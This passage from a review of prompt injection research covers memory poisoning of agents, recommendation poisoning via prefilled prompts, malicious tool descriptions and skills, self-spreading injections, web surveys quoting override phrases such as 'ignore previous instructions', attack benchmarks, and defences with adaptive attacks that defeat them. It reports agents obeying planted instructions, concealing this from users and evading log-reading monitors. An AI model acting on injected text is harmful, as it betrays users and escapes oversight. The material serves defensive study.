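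Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it in a separate later session. The table shows the share of 56 test cases that met all three conditions. In the last column, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Scheduled inbox check | User asks for inbox check | User also asks for a report |
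|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking for a report usually exposed the attack, but OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of those cases. The user would have had to notice the report and delete the entry. This is less likely during a scheduled check, because the agent may run while the user is away and send no message.

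Checks on a single session mostly failed, as the March and May example suggests. A classifier that inspected the emails missed 91.6% of the malicious ones. An auditing model that read the agent's full log missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude agent.

The researchers measured the success rates on false memories they already knew could work. They started with 200 and kept the 108 that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly, then split these between training and testing. A real attacker's false memory might have no effect even if the agent saved it. The researchers also ran all the tests on their own installations.

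### Planting memories in ChatGPT and Claude

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately, adding attacks to documents such as news articles and code. The table shows results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in a setup where the model saves memories itself. To compare models fairly at the later stages, the researchers gave every model poisoned memories, whether or not it would have saved them.

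| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved for a related request | Acted on it once retrieved | Retrieved for an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% |

Claude resisted the attack better than the other models almost entirely because it refused to save the poisoned memory. Once such a memory was stored and retrieved for a related task, Claude, like the others, acted on it in most cases. A saved memory looks like a fact about the user, so following it can seem helpful. The full attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones.

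The software around the model also affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. Optimised instructions not to save memories from outside content cut GPT-5.5's rate of saving false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised it again to 15.2%, and the same adaptation raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

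The researchers also tried the attack on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. This shows that the attack works on deployed products, but it is weak evidence of how often, because they chose the 25 cases from attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments. They did not report whether the planted memories changed later conversations on these sites.

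### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies have already used memory poisoning for marketing. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports on a February 2026 investigation by Microsoft, which calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found more than 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages. The buttons used web addresses that fill in an assistant's prompt in advance, a feature many assistants support. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contained an instruction to remember the company, for example as a preferred source. Users clicked to get a summary, and the assistant could then treat the company's wording as the user's own preference.

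This route bypasses instruction-data separation because the hidden request reaches the model as part of the user's message rather than as outside content. To prevent this, the assistant would need to show the whole prompt before sending it, or ask before saving a memory. The companies did not have to steal anything to benefit, since a slight preference for one brand in later shopping advice would be worth money, and the user might never notice it. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments.

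Microsoft's figures count attempts in one channel. They do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or whether any recommendation changed.

### Tool descriptions and skills

An agent also relies on text from the people who make its tools. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and what inputs it needs, which the model reads before deciding which tool to call. An attacker who writes the description can add an instruction, such as one for the model to copy a private file into one of the tool's inputs. The instruction could also concern a different tool, so the attacker's tool does not have to run.

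A tool description is in the context window from the first step, which probably gives an attacker an advantage. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary injections in tasks with four rounds of tool use. Injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. The tasks in these groups may have differed in other ways, but the model processes early text again at every later decision. A poisoned description would have at least as many chances to influence the model as a first-round injection, and would return in every new session.

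Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users install to teach an agent a task. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in data does not protect against a malicious skill. The user has to decide whether to trust the skill's author, who can change the text or code after the user has approved it.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool that let agents send email, had worked normally for 15 versions before an update made it secretly send a copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The change was in the tool's code, but an update can replace a tool's description in the same way. In February 2026, Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Most included instructions for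 users to install malware disguised as required software, so the count mainly reflects attacks on people rather than on models. It also does not measure how many people installed the skills.

### Injections that copy themselves

One agent's output often becomes another agent's input. An injection that makes an agent copy it into its messages can therefore spread without further work by the attacker. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of spread in 2023 with an assistant that forwarded a malicious email to its user's contacts.

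Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied it in more detail in 2024 with Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. They built email assistants that retrieved old messages to help write replies. When an assistant retrieved a malicious email from its collection, the text made the model copy the injection into its reply along with personal data. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could repeat the process. The collection of old emails acted as a memory that kept the injection available between sessions.

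Whether such an injection spreads widely depends on how many new agents each infected one reaches:

R = n × p

An infected agent passes the injection to an average of R = np other agents, where n is the number of agents that receive its messages and p is the probability that a message makes the receiving agent pass the injection on. If an infected agent writes to 20 others and p is 3%, R is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. If p is 10%, R is 2 and the number of infected agents doubles with each round, until most of the agents receiving the messages already have the injection. Memory can raise n because an agent that stores the injection keeps sending it. Requiring a person to approve each message lowers p only if that person notices the added text.

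Cohen and colleagues ran Morris II only on assistants they had built. None of the real attacks described so far used an injection that copied itself from one victim's agent to another's, so evidence of such spread still comes from laboratories. Differences between products may be one obstacle to it, since the same text has to work on each recipient's model, and the recipient's software has to let the model send messages.

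## How common hidden instructions are and how often models obey them

The risk from prompt injection on the web depends on how many hidden instructions agents come across and how often models obey them. Researchers estimate the first by searching web archives, and the second by giving models pages or tasks that contain such instructions.

### Searching the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly one website).

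The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Because they searched these services specifically for the phrases, only the Common Crawl results show how common the instructions are.

Site owners had written 80.6% of the Common Crawl instructions. Another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements on someone else's platform. Only 1.8% were in visitors' comments and posts, the route that Graf and colleagues studied for poisoning training data. A single owner can put the same text on many pages, so page counts exaggerate how many people are adding instructions. For example, all 1,463 pages with instructions to write a story on some topic were on two hosts.

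About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in places that browsers never display. Just over half of the total were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Software that gives a model only the page's text would leave out the headers, so many of the instructions probably never reach a model.

Another 4,608 instructions were in parts of the page that browsers normally show. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded these pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of the instructions as concealed and 236 as visible. Most of the others were no longer on the pages. They defined concealed text broadly, including text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessibility. Many people can still read such text.

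### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction could have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Reply with random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
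| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's own instructions |

Most of these people seem to want AI systems to leave their sites alone. An instruction to return random numbers spoils the data a scraper collects, and a request for a particular word can expose an automated account at sign-up. Of the promotional instructions, 48 recommended a job candidate, like the hidden CV line that David C described. More dangerous instructions were rare. Besides the 13 attempts at data theft, 157 instructions were meant to make the system run a command, such as one to delete a database.

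Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that it had found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. One site tried to send agents to a page that loads text forever. Some site owners had harmless aims, such as adding useful context to AI summaries of their pages. Google classed attempts to steal data or delete a user's files as malicious, and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

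That increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts. It could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The malicious examples were mostly crude, and Google attributes most of them to individual site owners running experiments or pranks. It did not find significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Most of the wider prompt injection activity is not new. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old archived copies of 89% of their Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained a prompt injection. This is compatible with the increase Google reported, which covers only malicious injections.

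### False matches and missed attacks

A phrase search finds many pages that only discuss prompt injection, such as tutorials, research papers and news articles. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl but confirmed only 43% of them. They grouped similar matches and reviewed the groups by hand, checking whether the text gave an instruction to a model or just described one. Google used its Gemini model to judge whether suspicious text belonged to the surrounding document, and people then reviewed the results.

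These checks remove false matches but cannot find attacks that the search missed. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found were meant to replace the model's current task, but this is partly because many of their search phrases describe exactly that. Such a search could have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded as a business request to a person, as well as instructions in images, in other languages or in disguised text.

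Neither team searched private email or company documents, and Common Crawl contains little social media. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. The real attacks on email assistants and sales forms described in earlier sections used channels that neither team examined.

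### How models respond to instructions from real pages

To find out whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials, and read the responses to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of writing a summary.

| Format of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
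|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models obeyed hidden instructions most often, in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, models available only through their developers' services obeyed in 0.6% of trials.

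The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the code that shows an instruction was hidden. Many trials in the longer formats failed because the page did not fit in the model's context window. Leaving out the failed trials would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so failures do not explain most of the difference. But the small models followed hidden instructions most often and were the most likely to fail on long pages, so HTML may look safer than it is.

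The plain-text figure could also be too low. An instruction in an HTTP header would not appear in text extracted from the page, so in some of these trials the model may never have read the instruction.

In six trials, the model pointed out that the injected instruction was suspicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Most of the instructions were crude and the models had no tools, so the experiment does not show how often a well-written attack would make an agent take a harmful action.

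### A fake software licence and a fake DeBank site

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two malicious campaigns the security company found on the web. One used a website that looked like documentation for a Python library. Its operators filled the page with search terms so it would rank highly in searches for help installing the library. They used off-screen text and data intended for search engines to tell agents that fixing an error required buying a $3 developer licence.

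Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a test environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made a payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so a model that did not pay might do so on another attempt.

The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page. Zscaler suspects the payments came from earlier attacks, so there is no evidence that any real agent had paid for the licence.

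The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to rank the fake site as the official source. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy, varying the other pages it showed them.

| Pages given to the model | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| Fake site and the real DeBank site | None |
| Fake site and other sources, without the real site | GPT-5.4 |
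| Fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A trustworthy page for comparison seems to have helped the models, as it does for RAG systems with conflicting sources. Zscaler reports no test with the hidden text removed, so some models may have believed the pages' visible false claims without obeying any hidden instruction. The fake site copied DeBank's name and appearance, and the licence page showed its payment options openly to human visitors.

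### Scoring the user's task and the attacker's task

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, provides simulated applications such as email and banking, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent reads. After each run, code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. The benchmark scores the two separately because an agent that refuses every request will never obey an attacker but is useless.

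In the office assistant example, the user's task would be to pay a genuine invoice and the attacker's would be to make a second payment. An agent that makes both payments completes the user's task but fails on security, while one that makes neither is secure but unhelpful. AgentDojo also runs the user's tasks without an attack, which shows how much useful work the agent normally completes and how much a defence reduces that amount.

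*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its agents can run any command in an isolated environment, while AgentDojo gives agents a set of specially made tools. The researchers combined 40 long tasks with 56 attacks, which they planted in places such as file names, configuration files and the output of programs. The attacks included stealing passwords, creating administrator accounts and installing unverified software.

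Code checked the environment for evidence of an attack, and a language model also judged the record of each run. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 15.4% when measured by the code and 19.6% when measured by the language model.

The two methods sometimes gave widely different results. For GPT-5.4, the code found successful attacks in 19.6% of runs and the judge in 12.6%. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers and found that it tended to miss attacks. The judge's lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is not good evidence of security either, because a spending limit cut many of that model's runs short.

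Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 followed the attacker's instruction in 26.3% of runs according to the judge, but completed the user's task in 94.3%. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the task. A user who checked only that the task was finished would probably not notice the attack.

The software around the model also affected the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since the researchers chose attacks that had already worked once. They also did not repeat failed attacks, some of which might have worked in the commercial agents.

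### Results by model and number of tries

Public contests let many people search for attacks at once. Nguyen and colleagues cite a contest by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) that produced over 8,000 successful attacks in 41 scenarios. All 13 models in the contest were vulnerable, including some that already had defences.

The security firm Gray Swan then worked with government institutes and AI developers on a follow-up benchmark. Participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses these attacks to compare models from different companies. The table shows the system card's figures beside results from other tests. All the Claude figures are for models without extra safeguards, except possibly those from The Decoder.

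| Model | Source | Attacker | Tries | Success | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Reused contest attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | At least one success |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Reused contest attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | At least one success |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | Reused contest attacks | 15 | 16.5% | At least one success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Reused contest attacks | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% | At least one success |
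| GPT-5.6 Luna | Anthropic | Reused contest attacks | 15 | 43.9% | At least one success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Instructions hidden in content | 1 | 3.77% | Share of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 / 100 | 4.7% / 63% | At least one success |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browsing | Anthropic | Adaptive program | 100 per environment | 8.0% | Share of attempts |
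| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | VentureBeat | Repeated attacks | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | At least one success |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Nguyen and colleagues | Planted instruction | 1 | 41.9% | Share of runs |

The two Claude Opus 4.5 rows report success in different units. Both tests allowed 100 tries, but the 63% is how often at least one try worked, while Anthropic calculated the 8.0% from all attempts. The tests also used different attacks, so neither figure can be converted into the other. Anthropic's newer browser safeguards reduced the 8.0% to 1.4%.

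The contest benchmark may not compare companies on equal terms. Anthropic ran the Claude models without added safeguards, but tested competitors through their public services, which may include some. Anthropic considers the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly while writing the attacks. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who can adapt to Claude Opus 5 may exceed the 2.0% success rate, as Anthropic's coding test in the first section suggests.

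Results can also vary greatly between activities. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a computer's graphical interface, the attack success rate was 78.6%, and 57.1% with added safeguards. By contrast, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

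### From one try to a campaign

The formula in the first section gives the chance of at least one success in repeated tries. If N agents read the same hostile page and each obeys with probability p, the expected number of successes is

N × p

If 10,000 agents read a page containing hidden instructions, the attack would succeed about 20 times at Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2% and about 310 times at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%. The attacker pays nothing extra for each visit, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still be profitable.

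The web survey gives a much lower estimate for ordinary browsing. If agents read a billion random pages, about 8,000 would contain one of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues searched for. At the 0.6% rate for models available only through their developers' services, about 50 of those instructions would succeed, and most would make the agent do something like return random numbers. But attackers can also draw agents to their pages. The operators of the fake library site designed it to appear when a developer or coding agent searched for installation help, when buying a missing licence could seem like part of the job.

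## Training models and classifiers to tell data from instructions

A model with perfect instruction-data separation would use the information in a supplier's email without obeying any command in it. Developers have tried to train models to do this, and have also used classifiers to catch commands before they reach the model. Researchers need a testable definition of separation to compare these methods.

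### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed placing the same short request, called a probe, first among the data and then among the instructions. Let s be a task, d the data for that task and x the probe, and let g(instructions, data) be the probability distribution of a model's responses. The separation score is

sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

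where + joins two texts and D measures how much two distributions differ. A model that simply runs its instructions and data together would respond the same way in both cases and score zero.

A model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute this exactly, so the researchers look for a single revealing word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in a judgement of the passage, so if it does appear, the model has answered the probe. The practical version of the score is

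separation = (probes answered as instructions but not as data) / (probes answered as instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among its instructions, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation is the share of those 80 that it doesn't answer in the data, which is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility is the share of all probes that it answers when they are among its instructions, which is 80%.

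Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests on nine models. They also tried the best of several prompts that told the model which part was data, and they fine-tuned the seven open models.

| Model | Separation, no defence | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no defence | Utility, best prompt | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | | 83.3% | 96.6% | |
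| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | | 79.2% | 83.2% | |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 59.7% | 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

More capable models were not better at separating data from instructions. The researchers suspect that weaker models often manage only one task at a time, while stronger ones complete their task and also answer the probe. Fine-tuning produced high separation, but partly by teaching models to ignore probes everywhere. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes that were proper instructions. GPT-4's high score with a good prompt may be inflated, because the researchers used GPT-4 to write much of the test.

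The probes are harmless questions that were not designed to get past a defence. The score therefore measures how a model normally treats commands in data, and an attacker who chooses the wording may succeed much more often than the probes did.

### Marking the data

Spotlighting, described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), requires no training. In the simplest version, the developer puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model never to obey instructions between the symbols. Another version, datamarking, inserts a special token throughout the document so that every part of it is marked.

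Google tested a defence that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly because the markers changed how the software split the injected phrases into tokens. Summaries of the emails stayed mostly as good as before. But a defence that breaks up familiar phrases depends on how the attacker writes, and Google expected it to work poorly in some languages. The markers also make the text longer, so processing it takes more computation.

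### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then the output of tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels, says that Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these three sources.

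OpenAI later gave application developers a level of their own between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting from the highest priority down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

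If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model should follow both the system message and the request, since they don't conflict.

Under this rule, a model can follow an instruction in tool output if it does not conflict with anything ranked above it, which strict separation would forbid. If a clerk tells the office assistant to pay whatever is due, an email requesting a second payment does not conflict with that instruction. The ranking alone gives the model no reason to refuse, so the model also has to learn that tool output is untrusted.

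Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules that a short program can check, such as keeping a password secret or including a certain word. During training, another model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break each rule, tested them on its current version and revised them. Across 16 tests, the share of responses that followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Resistance to a fixed set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public CyberSecEval 2 benchmark it rose only from 88% to 91%.

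They also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The first two results below are for the models alone. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each response.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

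Training made the model harder to attack for people who kept trying, which is better evidence of robustness than a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks. But these tasks used the same simple rules as the training, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that reads hostile web pages. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the finished one, and the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

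After this training, the model won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model on conversations like those in ChatGPT, down from 71%, while its scores on science and mathematics hardly changed. Guo and colleagues had included in the training harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model would not earn a reward by refusing everything. When they left these out, the average helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

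*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that hierarchy training makes a model give more weight to any text with a privileged label, so software that mislabels a stranger's text as privileged strengthens the attack. The training requires access to the model's weights, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes, so a company that rents a model has to rely on its supplier's training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models still followed the lower-priority instruction.

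### Reserved separators and preference training

*StruQ* (2024) puts instructions and data in separate sections of the input. Before the model receives the input, a front-end program joins the sections with special separator tokens. It deletes any such tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot type one to start a false instruction section. The developer then fine-tunes a model on examples that have commands in the data section, each paired with a response to the real instruction.

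If x is an input containing an injection and y_w is the response to the real instruction, StruQ minimises

loss = −log p(y_w | x)

This loss falls as the correct response becomes more probable. The paper reports good protection against attacks written by hand, with little reduction in usefulness, but only a partial improvement against attacks optimised by computer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) found that one optimised attack succeeded more than half the time.

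They blame the loss. In a classifier with two possible answers, raising the probability of one lowers the other. A language model has so many possible responses that training can make y_w more likely while barely changing y_l, the response that obeys the injection. SecAlign therefore trains on both. It keeps StruQ's approach of separators and a filter, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), but replaces the loss with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one response over another:

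loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x) ) − log( p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

- p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training.
- The first logarithm is positive when training has made the correct response more likely than it was.
- The second is positive when training has made the injected response more likely. The minus sign turns this into a penalty.
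- β sets how strongly a given change in these ratios affects the loss.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is low when that number is close to 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the injected one, the difference between the logarithms of the ratios is log 4. With β = 1, σ(log 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

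Software can insert a command into any existing example, and the right answer is already known, so no person has to judge the responses. Chen and colleagues trained on two simple kinds of injection and tested on six, including three that use optimisation. The handwritten attacks never succeeded on any of the five models. The optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, even though the attacker had the model's weights. They succeeded more than four times as often against StruQ.

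SecAlign reports no loss of usefulness, although Zverev and colleagues' fine-tuning, which also used preference optimisation, greatly reduced it. The two papers measure usefulness differently, which may explain part of the gap. Zverev and colleagues check whether a model answers an extra question attached to its instructions, and a model that has learned to ignore stray questions can fail that test but still do ordinary tasks well. SecAlign's tests used one instruction and one piece of data, not an agent that makes a series of tool calls. A developer who replaces the underlying model has to repeat the training.

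### Rotating the embeddings of data

In all of these methods, a word in an email enters the model with the same embedding as that word in the user's request, so the model has to work out the word's role from the surrounding text. Ye and colleagues' probes, described in the first section, suggested that writing style can outweigh the role tags when the model does this.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the embeddings themselves. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the software takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

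(a, b) → (−b, a)

Since a × (−b) + b × a = 0, the rotated embedding is at right angles to the original. The rotation preserves the embedding's length and the angles between data tokens, so it also preserves the relationships between words that the model learned in pretraining. The method adds no new parameters, but the developer must fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions and data so that it learns what the rotation means.

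Rotation raised the separation score of six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by 12 to 44 percentage points, compared with the same models using separators and a prompt that identified the data. It mostly did not reduce usefulness. It also made indirect injections succeed less often, although the training included no attacks.

| Benchmark | Average attack success, separators and prompt | Average attack success, rotation |
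|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training examples | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

The averages conceal large differences between models. On the last benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. To check that the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers gave injected commands ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else in the input. The model then followed the injected commands almost twice as often.

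ASIDE requires changing how the model runs, and the software must label every token as instruction or data in advance. An email program can do this easily because all incoming mail is data. The experiments covered only single exchanges, so the effect on long agent sessions is unknown.

### Input classifiers

A company that cannot retrain its model can put a classifier in front of it to block documents that seem to contain an injection. This works with any model, and many hidden instructions on the web are crude enough for a classifier to recognise. But the classifier has to process every document, which adds computation. It also needs regular updates as attacks change (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*).

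Blocking a document also removes the information the user wanted. In one test reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a classifier called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than retraining the agent did. But the agent behind the classifier completed the user's task 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for the retrained agent. Wen and colleagues note that classifiers can also flag legitimate requests from third parties, which are common in most people's inboxes.

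OpenAI raises a more basic objection to such classifiers, which it calls "AI firewalling". It argues that spotting a well-written injection amounts to spotting a lie. A real auditor or a thief could send the email described earlier, which says that finance has approved sharing the supplier list. A classifier that sees only the email must give both senders the same score, so it will either block the auditor's email or let the thief's email through. Better training on examples of attacks would not enable it to tell whether finance gave its approval. Classifiers can still be useful against hidden commands, but their ability to detect a plausible lie is limited.

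### Attacks designed against each defence

Most of the results so far come from tests against attacks that existed before the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Their team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, including Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text), StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. Others, such as Circuit Breakers and RPO, mainly address users who try to get harmful answers.

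Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with four general methods: following the target model's gradients, training an attacking model with rewards, having a model revise promising attacks over many generations, and asking people to devise attacks. More than 500 people took part in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work, then checked the successful attacks by hand.

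Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 withstood them. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that scores the user's and attacker's tasks separately, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching. The revised attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One of the automated attacks on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step required by the user's request, so repeating the request, as sandwiching does, did not help.

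The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. They did not measure the resources needed to break a defence, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Someone who sends one email to a company's assistant and cannot see the result is in a much weaker position. The experiments still show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that a defence is secure. This applies to SecAlign's results against handwritten attacks and to OpenAI's perfect score on its fixed test set.

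### Retraining on new attacks

Developers can also search for new attacks themselves and keep retraining their models against them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it when they succeeded. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it on a simulated agent, read the agent's full reasoning and revise the attack. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, so the attacking model has an advantage over them.

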